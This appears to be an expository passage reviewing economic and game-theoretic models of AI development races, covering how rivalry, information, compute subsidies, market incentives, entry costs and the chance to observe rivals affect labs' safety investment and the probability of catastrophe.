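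In their model, two equally capable states that know each other's capabilities choose a safety level of σ = 2/(em), or 1 (full safety) if this is greater than 1. With e = 1, they choose 0.2 when m = 10, 0.5 when m = 4, and 1 when m is 2 or less. Safety rises as m falls because cutting safety brings even close rivals little advantage in a less decisive race. States that know only their own capabilities increase safety more slowly as m falls. In an example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is therefore more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Knowing no capabilities is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

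Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with historical cases. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its number of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, the two countries could see each other's progress, were close, and competed hard. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and avoided a race. These cases fit the model, but they are few and were chosen to illustrate it. They also mainly show how fast states built weapons and rockets, and provide little evidence of how much safety those states gave up.

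Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, and not only the winner, can cause a disaster through dangerous tests. If both states' precautions count equally, the equilibrium safety level in the simplest example (two states, μ = e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities) falls from 0.5 to 0.25. It falls because each state's own carelessness now has only half as much effect on the overall risk, which also depends on its rival's precautions.

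In all these models, developers choose their safety level only once. When they can react to each other over time, hidden capabilities may instead make restraint harder to sustain, as the next section explains. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which studies when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a less advanced state waits to deploy until it catches up if it is not very capable or if the two states are only moderately hostile.

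### When cheaper compute buys safety

Teams in these races can become safer only by slowing down. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers can also buy more compute, so a government or cloud provider could influence safety through the price of compute.

Suppose a developer increases both kinds of compute by a factor of k. In the formulas introduced earlier, extra safety compute multiplies safety by k^α. Performance rises by k^β, which multiplies safety by k^(−θβ). Together these give

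new safety = old safety · k^(α − θβ)

More compute improves safety if θ is less than α/β and reduces it if θ is greater. Jensen and colleagues compute the Nash equilibria and find that, when developers are identical, cheaper compute increases safety if θ is below this threshold and mostly increases performance if θ is above it.

For example, let α = β = 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1. In the model, a safety value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1 against a developer causing a disaster, or a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. If the developer uses four times the compute, split in the same proportions, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 92.7 percent when θ = 0.5 and falls to 86.4 percent when θ = 1.5. A general subsidy would therefore make a disaster less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

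Jensen and colleagues mention evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger, which suggests that α and β may be similar. The evidence does not show how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe, so θ could still be on either side of the threshold.

A large enough subsidy for one developer also makes it very hard for the others to compete, so the subsidised developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. In the model, the probability of disaster then approaches zero, as long as developers lose more than the prize in a disaster. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely. The large subsidy works only because the prize is fixed. If a developer still earned more from greater performance after its rivals had fallen behind, it would have a reason to keep improving performance.

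Subsidising the developer that cares most about safety works reliably only under certain conditions. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than the other thinks it is, helping the more cautious one reduces the risk. If their beliefs differ only moderately, helping the less cautious one can be better. If they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, helping the less cautious one is often better. The advantage lets it put more effort into safety, while the more cautious developer, now behind, cuts safety less than its rival would have in the same position.

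Jensen and colleagues find that when greater performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a moderate subsidy does less harm if it goes to the more productive developer, because a wider gap between developers reduces the pressure to cut safety. If the trade-off is strong enough, giving no subsidy is better still. They did not prove these results, but solved the model for many combinations of parameter values and kept the claims that held in all of them.

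### Firms that compete on safety

Some AI failures are frequent and visible, and they drive customers away. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that want to avoid such failures. In the paper, one provider supplies a large language model to several downstream firms, which use it to produce competing goods. For example, travel agencies might use a chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

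The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. The firms do further safety training of their own, and finally decide how much to produce. Only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, through fines or lost reputation. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + L/D^z

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and D is the amount of useful safety data. L is the accident cost per unit when D = 1, and z measures how quickly more data reduces it. With z = 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents. The provider's data helps every firm but fits each firm's needs less well than its own. It might take 100 examples from the provider to help as much as 10 of the firm's own.

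A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it produces more and takes sales from its rivals. It ignores their losses, as developers do in Tullock's contest, and this makes it invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Let γ measure how similar the goods are, from 0 for unrelated goods to 1 for identical ones. If one of n firms reduces its unit cost slightly, the ratio of its own gain to the industry's gain is

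(2 + γ(n − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With three firms and γ = 0.8, the ratio is 2.33, so 57 percent of the firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. If z = 0.5, each firm uses 76 percent more safety data than would be best for the industry. With two firms and γ = 0.5, each firm uses 21 percent more.

Investing more than the industry would like can still be worthwhile, because safer and cheaper production also benefits customers. If that benefit is counted, firms invest too much only when γ²(n − 1) + γ is greater than 2. This never happens with two firms, and with γ = 0.5 it requires at least eight. The calculation leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents.

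More competition also does not always make products safer. When a third firm joins two others at γ = 0.8, each firm sells less and so gains less from reducing its accident costs. In the example with z = 0.5, each firm's safety data falls by about 10 percent. The industry's preferred amount falls further, so the firms exceed it by more than before.

The provider has weaker incentives because its safety training benefits every firm, but it receives only part of that benefit through the fees. Suppose it receives half, under a subscription fee, and its data loses usefulness at the rate in the example above. If the firms also collect data, the provider collects only a quarter as much as would be best for the industry. The firms collect the rest, so their products are no less safe, but each pays for training that the provider could have done once for everyone. If there are enough firms, the provider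 may do so much training that the firms do none. It then determines the safety of every product, and may invest either more or less than would be best for the industry.

Making the provider legally responsible for accidents would not necessarily change this. Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety investment stays the same. A minimum safety requirement doesn't reduce investment in the model, but a very strict one could make firms stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

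This model's assumptions differ from those of a race in several ways. There is no single prize to win, and AI does not let one firm drive out the others. Extra safety data never makes the product less useful, and accidents are frequent enough that more training data reduces them predictably. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the result doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues' prediction about a dangerous race to build the first powerful AI.

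### Whether buyers see and pay for safety

The model reverses the usual result mainly because it assumes that firms lose money when their products are unsafe. If buyers ignored accidents and nobody fined the firms, L would be zero and even the fiercest competitors would do no safety training. If the firms bore a tenth of the accident costs and z were 0.5, they would use 78 percent less safety data whenever their own training determines the level of safety.

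Changing the same assumption in the model of Armstrong and colleagues has the opposite effect. Suppose each unit of safety still takes 1 from a team's score but also adds v, because customers prefer safe systems. Cutting safety now improves the score by only 1 − v per unit, so for v below 1 the equilibrium becomes

σ = μ/(ne(1 − v)), or 1 if this is greater than 1

With five teams and μ = e = 1, safety rises from 0.2 when v = 0 to 0.4 when v = 0.5, and to full safety when v = 0.8. If v is greater than 1, safety improves a team's chances, and every team chooses full safety however many rivals it has. This can happen even if safety reduces performance, as long as customers value safety enough to make up for the loss.

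*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews research on ordinary products and reports that firms take less care, relative to the efficient level, when customers know less about a product's safety. A firm's reputation can partly replace this knowledge, but less effectively when there are more competitors or their products are more alike. More competition can also reduce the return on safety research that a firm must pay for upfront, because each firm sells less. So adding competitors may not increase safety, even when customers value it.

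Customers who notice a chatbot's repeated mistakes can switch to another company, but they have no experience of a catastrophe that has never happened, and most of its victims might not be customers. Fines or legal liability could make developers pay for risks that customers don't see, but a developer cannot pay more than it owns. AI companies may therefore compete hard to prevent embarrassing answers while spending far too little on preventing a disaster.

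## The pace of development when catastrophe would hit every developer

A developer that fears a catastrophe can slow down to give safety research more time. If the catastrophe would hit everyone, most of the benefit of slowing down goes to the developer's rivals, and the delay also makes the developer less likely to win the race. Gan combines both effects in one formula.

### Gan's takeoff period

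Gan models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs go through this period separately, each with its own compute. At the start, each lab chooses the share of its compute that goes to capability research and keeps to it throughout. Safety research is fixed at 5 percent.

Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. A lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into research finishes in 18 months, and one that puts in 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because the slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each stage.

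The *hazard* is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs. If the hazard adds up to H over a period, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent. In Gan's model, part of the hazard comes from using a capable system, and part from training a more capable one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both.

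Slower development therefore lets labs know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them to the danger for more months. If all the labs have a research share of 50 percent, one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.11 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.03 through longer exposure. The net reduction of 0.083 would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Gan calls this net reduction the value of a month, written here as M.

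### What a lab gains by arriving a month earlier

A lab that arrives after T months expects a payoff of

(chance of no catastrophe) · e^(−δT) · (V · p + E)

Here δ is the monthly discount rate, V the prize, p the lab's chance of winning it, and E the value of the lab's own enterprise. Suppose n labs all have the same research share, and one of them speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. Its payoff changes in three ways:

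- Cumulative hazard rises by M/n, because each lab causes one nth of the total. The lab's expected payoff falls by the same proportion.
- The lab receives its payoff a month sooner, which raises its value by δ.
- The lab's chance of winning rises by κ(n − 1)/n². Here κ is the *contest sensitivity*, and e^κ is the factor by which a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival. The better chance raises the payoff by κ(n − 1)π/n, where π = V/(V + nE) is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

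In a Nash equilibrium, the loss equals the gains, so M/n = δ + κ(n − 1)π/n. Multiplying by n gives

M = nδ + κ(n − 1)π

The right side is the minimum reduction in hazard for which a lab will accept another month of delay. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, all labs arrive together, so none can improve its odds by hurrying. Each lab then takes the whole hazard into account, and the minimum is just δ.

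Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The hurdle for a racing lab is then the sum of three parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | δ | 0.25 |
| Hazard that falls on rivals | (n − 1)δ | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(n − 1)π | 7.5 |
| Total | nδ + κ(n − 1)π | 8.3 |

Gan calls the second part the hazard externality. It arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so a month's delay must remove three times as much hazard to offset the same loss from discounting.

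| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no reward for speed (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 percent can still be a lot of compute, because a lab's total compute keeps growing. After 69 months the total is about 2,900 times what the lab started with, so 0.06 percent of it is more than the lab's entire starting compute.

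Under the common rule, each lab would expect a payoff of about 1.6 times its enterprise value, compared with 0.48 times in the race. But a lab that slowed down alone would achieve only 27 percent of the common rule's reduction in the probability of catastrophe. If one lab adopted the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent.

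### How much the contest matters

The figures for three racing labs are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the research share of 50 percent. He then chose κ so that racing labs would pick that share. M is 8.3 percent at that share, and the other two parts of the hurdle add up to 0.75 percent, which leaves 7.5 percent for the contest. The contest part is large because of the speed Gan assumed, so its size isn't evidence that head starts matter that much.

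Other assumptions change the results considerably. If racing labs put 25 percent of their compute into research, the probability of catastrophe is 66 percent. If κ stays the same but the prize is only a quarter of what the labs have at stake, they put 8.4 percent into research and the probability is 49 percent. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to 12 months or less, labs put 95 percent of their compute into research.

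How much the contest matters also depends on whether it is removed first. Removing it first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab must first count all the hazard its own research adds, the hurdle falls to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 percent, the research share to 3.1 percent, and the probability of catastrophe to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning.

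If the probability of catastrophe under full-speed development is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, so the hazard externality matters more than the contest. If the probability is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality alone are enough to raise labs' research share above 50 percent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for such risks, although the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an estimate that doesn't assume one. His conclusion that the contest causes most of the danger therefore depends on the danger being very large.

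### More labs, more safety research and open publication

In Gan's baseline, extra labs don't add to total hazard by themselves, but they make the race faster, since each lab ignores more of the hazard it adds and has one more rival from which to win the prize:

| Racing labs | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
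| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The outcome is the same with five labs as with four, because safety research takes 5 percent of each lab's compute, which leaves at most 95 percent for capability.

If each new lab instead adds its own full hazard, the contest part of the hurdle peaks at 7.5 percent with three labs. It is 6.75 percent with two or five, so labs may slow down a little when a fourth joins. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five that Gan considers.

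Forcing labs to do more safety research makes speed less dangerous and so more attractive, which offsets part of the benefit. When every lab has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. With a 25 percent improvement, the risk would be 63 percent if labs kept their research share at 50 percent, but they raise it to 61 percent and the risk is 66 percent. An agreement on safety controls that leaves speed to each company, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, could therefore lose part of its benefit.

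With 25 percent in safety and 75 percent in research, the labs have no compute left for customers. They can do this in the model because income from customers doesn't enter their payoff. Real labs need that income or investors to replace it, so they would probably reach a limit well before 95 percent, and the offset could be smaller than Gan calculates.

Publishing all research results immediately would slow labs to the pace of the common rule. Every lab would then work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also speed up all of them equally, by 1/n of its own effort. The extra hazard and the earlier arrival would both shrink by the same factor, leaving the condition M = δ. According to Gan, real publication would achieve less because labs publish after a delay, keep some results private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. The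 benefit depends on nobody having a head start, so a lab that published only its older results would still be racing.

### When labs must do better than their rivals

Gan considers only labs that maximise their own payoff. The following derivation, which is not in his paper, applies Schaffer's condition for an evolutionarily stable strategy to Gan's payoff, assuming the n labs are the whole population.

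Suppose every lab has the same research share and one raises its share, so that it arrives at T′ instead of T. Its chance of winning is now p′, and each rival's is p. Let S be the chance of no catastrophe. The expected payoffs are

faster lab: S · e^(−δT′) · (V · p′ + E)

each rival: S · e^(−δT) · (V · p + E)

The risk is shared, so S is the same in both lines. S falls when one lab speeds up, but this does not affect which lab earns more. The faster lab always earns more because it arrives earlier and is more likely to win, so no research share below the upper limit is stable. At the limit, a lab can only slow down, and it would then earn less than its rivals. The only stable outcome in which all labs do the same is therefore a research share of 95 percent, with a takeoff of 14.6 months and an 81 percent probability of catastrophe.

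In Gan's baseline, a single lab that raises its share from 50 to 95 percent lowers its own expected payoff by a little under 1 percent and each rival's by about 13 percent. A profit-maximising lab wouldn't do this, but under selection the faster lab gains on its rivals because they lose more. Once all three labs have raised their shares to 95 percent, each expects 0.36 times its enterprise value, down from 0.48.

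The size of the danger makes no difference to this result. Labs would also race at the limit if κ were zero, because the fastest lab would still collect its payoff first. Profit-maximisers in the same situation would choose a research share of 0.33 percent. Safety research would also suffer if labs could choose how much to do, because it protects every lab equally and so gives none an advantage. Complete and immediate publication would remove the pressure to race, because all labs would then arrive together with equal payoffs and selection would favour neither fast nor slow ones.

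With private risk, each lab's chance of survival depends on its own research share, so survival doesn't cancel when their payoffs are compared. Suppose also that one lab's ruin doesn't change the others' odds. Setting the effect of a small change on the lab's own payoff equal to its effect on a rival's gives

M = δ + κπ

In Gan's baseline this is 4.0 percent, compared with 2.75 percent for profit-maximisers who face the same private risk. The corresponding research share is 3 to 8 percent. Selection makes labs somewhat more reckless in this case, but labs that go too fast fall behind because they ruin themselves more often.

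Labs may care partly about their own payoff and partly about their rivals'. If a lab maximises its own payoff minus w times the average payoff of its rivals, the hurdle under shared risk becomes

M = (nδ + κπ(n − 1 + w)) / (1 − w)

With w = 0 this is Gan's Nash condition, and as w approaches 1 the hurdle grows without bound. In the baseline, w = 0.2 gives a hurdle of 11.3 percent, which is enough to push all three labs to the 95 percent limit. A little concern about relative position could therefore have a large effect. The exact figure depends on κ, which Gan fitted to an assumed speed.

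Imitation makes the problem worse. Investors and managers can compare labs only before a catastrophe, when the fast ones look successful. If the risk were private, they would sometimes see a fast lab fail and could learn from it.

### Deploying at an expected loss

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the danger also cancels out, although the players maximise their own payoffs. Two states can each deploy AGI first, at a cost of I. With probability u the system is safe and the first state wins V. Otherwise both states suffer damage D. If the loser of a safe race gets nothing, the expected payoffs are

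deploying first: uV − (1 − u)D − I

following: −(1 − u)D

Deploying first is better than following if the prize V exceeds I/u, however large D is. But the state that deploys first expects a gain only if V exceeds (I + (1 − u)D)/u. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". With u = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. For a prize of 30, the expected loss is 6 from deploying first and 20 from following. If D were 1,000, the region would extend to 262.5.

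In this example, the region would disappear if the loser of a safe race received 40 percent of the prize, or if a state that deployed an unsafe system faced a penalty of 2D. The penalty works because it falls only on the state that deploys. But a state would have to deposit the money in advance, and the paper concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, its rival deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster, so waiting does not reduce the risk. If the rival might also wait while safety research continued, D would matter again. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down reduces at least its own part of the hazard, so profit-maximising labs race more slowly when the danger is greater.

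### Firms that can see each other stop

Labs in Gan's model choose their pace once and can't respond to one another, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) can. Each firm improves its technology at a constant speed until it decides to stop permanently. The hazard of catastrophe depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and ends when both firms have stopped. They then keep earning profits from what they have built.

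If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends between two limits. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed the rival was about to stop. It would do so once the hazard was at least as large as the rate at which further progress would raise its own profit. No equilibrium goes beyond this point, because if one firm stops there, the other sees it and has no reason to continue alone. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

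In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, with a year as the unit of time, progress raises the total income a firm competes for at a rate of 0.3. A firm that is level with its rival also gains market share by moving ahead, which raises its profit at a further rate of 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. It reaches 0.8 at the upper limit of 3.5 years, and the probability of catastrophe by then is 78 percent. At the lower limit of 1.9 years, the probability is 44 percent. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for these values, in which one firm has the role of stopping first, both firms continue to the upper limit.

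Two firms that could commit to stopping together would do so after one year, because neither gains market share while they advance together. Their probability of catastrophe would be 22 percent. Being able to observe each other keeps these firms from racing endlessly, but they still face most of the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped first loses market share and the hazard continues. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until catastrophe, though there are still others in which they stop. If it is short enough, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. The firms may race past the upper limit because each wants the other to stop first, but the average extra time shrinks in proportion to the delay.

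In another example, the hazard is constant at 1 a year, the discount rate is 0.1, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. An endless race is then an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. Slow news therefore does little to prevent firms from stopping such a dangerous technology when each knows that the other is rational.

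Distrust matters more. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a kind that never stops, whatever happens. With an average delay of two years, the example has three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Nobody ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, or may never stop |
| Above 17% | Stopping at once is possible, and an endless race between rational firms becomes less likely as trust grows |

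If the chance is 50 percent, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4 percent. A little trust is enough because the technology is so dangerous. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the middle zone would disappear, and a firm would need to think its rival was at least 38 percent likely to be rational before endless racing stopped being an equilibrium.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can also make it harder to stop. With the original hazard of 1 and an 8.3 percent chance that the rival is rational, two rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment if the news takes three years on average to arrive. If it takes one year they can't, because the wait for proof is now short enough that each would rather continue until it has seen the other stop. At six months an agreement is possible again, because a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping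 first is worth the risk. Better monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement between firms that hardly trust each other, unless the improvement is large.

All these results assume that stopping development ends the danger. If a dangerous system stays dangerous after development stops, firms respond only to the hazard that further development would add. A severe hazard that no longer grows wouldn't stop them, and a higher constant hazard would prolong the race, since firms would have less future profit to protect.

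### When firms can keep pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and resume development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. A firm is *pacing* when it advances exactly as fast as safety knowledge, and *racing* when it develops at full speed.

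Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, with a greater than b. If the hazard has the same value whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Both firms' profits grow faster when they race, by more than enough to make up for the danger.
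- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. A firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

Suppose a is 20 percent a year, b is 10 percent, the discount rate is 30 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. The hazard thresholds are then 5 and 10 percent a year. At a hazard of 9 percent, each firm is worth 4.0 years of current profit if both pace and 3.4 if both race. Both would therefore prefer that outcome in which they pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race at all times does best to race too.

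If the hazard grows as capability moves further ahead of safety, similar thresholds apply to an average that reflects how the danger builds up during a race. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms favour pacing. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as development.

Firms can sustain pacing in two ways. When one firm is ahead, it can hold back until the other catches up, after which both advance at the same speed as safety. The leading firm loses its lead by waiting, and it won't wait if safety is too far behind. When the firms are level and the hazard is no higher than the upper threshold, they can also threaten to race forever if either one speeds up. This threat sustains pacing if, at every later point, both firms would rather keep pacing than race. The labs in Gan's model can't make this threat because they choose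 their pace only once, and a voluntary pledge to slow down would fail there.

The threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. Suppose a firm releases each new system after a fixed delay, and only then does the system become visible, earn profits and cause danger. A firm could race in secret during the delay and keep its lead after its rival responded. In the example with a 9 percent hazard, pacing survives delays of up to about six years. With a 6 percent hazard, it survives delays of only up to about ten months, since the firms have less to lose from a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research could shorten the delay. Faster observation never makes pacing harder in this model, though it can in the earlier one, where firms doubted each other's rationality.

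Schaffer's test is harder to pass, because a catastrophe ends both firms' profits and so doesn't change which firm is ahead. This derivation is also not in Fudenberg and Koh's paper. If the rival responds immediately, a firm that starts racing gains no lead and earns the same as its rival. If the rival takes a year to respond, the firm builds a lead of half a year's progress at full speed. In the example, its profit is then 16 percent higher than its rival's from the time the rival responds until a catastrophe occurs. With a hazard of 9 percent and a one-year delay, a profit-maximising firm would keep pacing, but a firm that had to outperform its rival would race.

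## How entry and the number of developers change investment

A developer may have to decide how much to invest without knowing how many rivals it has. Some companies announce their plans, but a government programme may be secret, and a large technology company can join or leave the race within a year. The number of rivals also depends on how much developers are willing to spend, because fewer enter an expensive race.

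### Not knowing how many rivals there are

Suppose there are n potential developers and each is active with probability p, independently of the others. An active developer chooses its investment before it learns who else is active. If it knew that it had i active rivals, its Nash investment would be rVi/(i + 1)². Lim and Matros showed in 2009 that its investment under uncertainty is the average of these amounts, weighted by the probability of each number of rivals:

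x = rV · Σ_{i=1}^{n−1} C(n−1, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−1−i) · i/(i + 1)²

Here C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to pick i rivals out of n − 1. For five potential developers, V = 100 and r = 1, the results are:

| Probability of being active (p) | Nash investment of each active developer | Expected Nash total | ESS investment of each active developer | Expected ESS total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 25.3 |
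| 0.5 | 20.3 | 50.7 | 25.3 | 63.3 |
| 0.75 | 18.8 | 70.6 | 23.5 | 88.3 |
| 1 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

An active developer invests most when p is about a half. When p is low, it probably has no rival, in which case any investment wins. When p is high, it probably has several rivals, and each unit of investment adds less to its chance of winning. Total investment still keeps rising with p, because the increase in the number of active developers outweighs the fall in what each one invests.

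Gu and colleagues prove that the evolutionarily stable investment is n/(n − 1) times the Nash investment at every participation probability p, the same ratio as when everyone is certain to take part. A deviator's rivals lose whatever chance of winning it gains, so the average loss across all n − 1 rivals, including the inactive ones, is 1/(n − 1) of the deviator's gain. A lower p reduces the gain but doesn't change this proportion.

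Total investment under selection is rV regardless of the number of developers when everyone takes part, but it depends on that number when participation is uncertain. With p = 0.5, V = 100 and r = 1, the expected total rises from 25 with two potential developers to 41 with three and 63 with five, partly because in a small group there is often nobody to compete with. The expected total exceeds the prize only if r is greater than 1 and p is high enough.

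Total investment in a single race can still exceed the prize if enough developers happen to be active. In the table's Nash equilibrium at p = 0.5, this requires all five developers, who then invest 101 between them. All five are active in 3 percent of races. Under selection, four active developers are enough, and at least four are active in 19 percent of races.

### Paying to enter

Now let each developer choose whether to enter, at a cost c. For an AI developer, this might be the cost of hiring a research team and buying the chips for a first competitive model. Developers decide at the same time, so none sees who else has entered. Fu, Jiao and Lu worked out the Nash equilibrium in 2015. All n developers enter if

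c ≤ V · (n − r(n − 1)) / n²

The right side is the profit that each would make, before the entry cost, if all of them entered. If c is higher, each enters with a probability p at which it expects to break even:

V · (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np) − x = c

The first term is an entrant's expected winnings. Someone wins the prize unless nobody enters. On average, np developers enter, and all entrants have the same chance of winning.

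With n = 3, r = 1 and V = 100, all three developers enter if entry costs at most 11.1. At an entry cost of 15, each enters with probability 0.89 and, without knowing who else has entered, invests 22.5. Their total spending, including entry costs, averages 99.9, which leaves them almost no profit. If they could see each other enter, two would join, invest 25 each and expect a profit of 10 each, and the third would stay out. Total spending would be 80.

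For evolutionary stability, Gu and colleagues find that all n developers enter if

c ≤ V · (n − r(n − 1)) / (n(n − 1))

and that at higher costs each enters with the probability p that solves

V · (1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)) / ((n − 1)p) − x = c

where x is now the evolutionarily stable investment. The left side is what a developer expects before the entry cost when one of its rivals has stayed out. The rival that stayed out earns zero, so it falls behind if the others, racing without it, make a profit. Developers that are judged by comparison therefore keep entering until that profit has gone. A profit-maximiser stops earlier, because it looks at what it would earn itself after adding one more competitor to the race.

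In the example with a cost of 15, all three developers enter under selection. Each invests 33.3, spends 48.3 in all and wins a third of the time, so it loses 15 on average. If one stayed out, it would avoid that loss and make 0, but the other two would each win half the time and make 50 − 33.3 − 15 = 1.7. Anyone comparing the three would conclude that staying out was a mistake, because the developer that stayed out made the least.

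| Entry cost | Nash: probability of entry | Nash: investment after entry | Nash: total spending | ESS: probability of entry | ESS: investment after entry | ESS: total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 22.2 | 96.7 | 100% | 33.3 | 130 |
| 15 | 89% | 22.5 | 99.9 | 100% | 33.3 | 145 |
| 30 | 63% | 20.4 | 94.8 | 75% | 32.7 | 140 |
| 60 | 30% | 12.6 | 66.3 | 36% | 21.8 | 89.4 |

Without entry costs, total spending exceeded the prize only when r was greater than 1. When entry costs count as spending, the total can exceed the prize even when r is below 1. Suppose r is 3/4, the prize is 100, and three developers each face an entry cost of 16.7. If they maximise profit, all three enter and invest another 16.7 each, for a total of exactly 100. Under selection, all three also enter, but each invests 25 on top of the entry cost, which brings the total to 125. Gu and colleagues calculate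 that in this example spending exceeds the prize at every entry cost between 8.3 and about 61, and reaches its highest total, 150, at an entry cost of 25.

Total spending under selection can reach at most nV/(n − 1), whatever r is. This is 1.5 times the prize with three potential developers and 1.11 times with ten. The effect of selection therefore depends a good deal on who counts as a potential developer. If every large technology company could enter, and investors compared those that did with those that didn't, n would be large and selection would add little to the Nash prediction. If only a handful of companies have the staff and the chips, selection could add half the prize or more.

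Sano and Ireland's objection about bankruptcy also matters more when entry has a cost. When entry was free and r was 1 or less, the stable investment made no loss, so the objection did not apply. With an entry cost of 15, each developer in the example expects to lose 15 even at r = 1. The prediction therefore holds only if patient investors cover these losses, even in races where a lead in investment matters only moderately.

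### Entrants that overrate themselves

Developers may also enter an unprofitable race because they misjudge it. In the overconfidence model of Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, each developer believes that its own investment is λ times as effective as it is. Developers see how many others have entered, and each joins if it expects to do better than it would elsewhere. For r = 1 and an entry cost c, they keep joining as long as

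V · λ² / (λ + n − 1)² ≥ c

With V = 100 and c = 15, two realistic developers enter. If λ = 1.5, three enter, and if λ = 2, four do. Each of the four invests 24, believes it has a 40 percent chance of winning, and expects a profit of 1. Its real chance is 25 percent, and it loses 14 on average. Including c, the four spend 156 in total, almost twice what the two realistic developers would.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that the number of entrants never falls as overconfidence grows. Greater overconfidence makes a developer think more highly of its chances, which encourages it to enter. It can also make everyone already in the race invest more, which discourages newcomers, but the first effect always outweighs the second.

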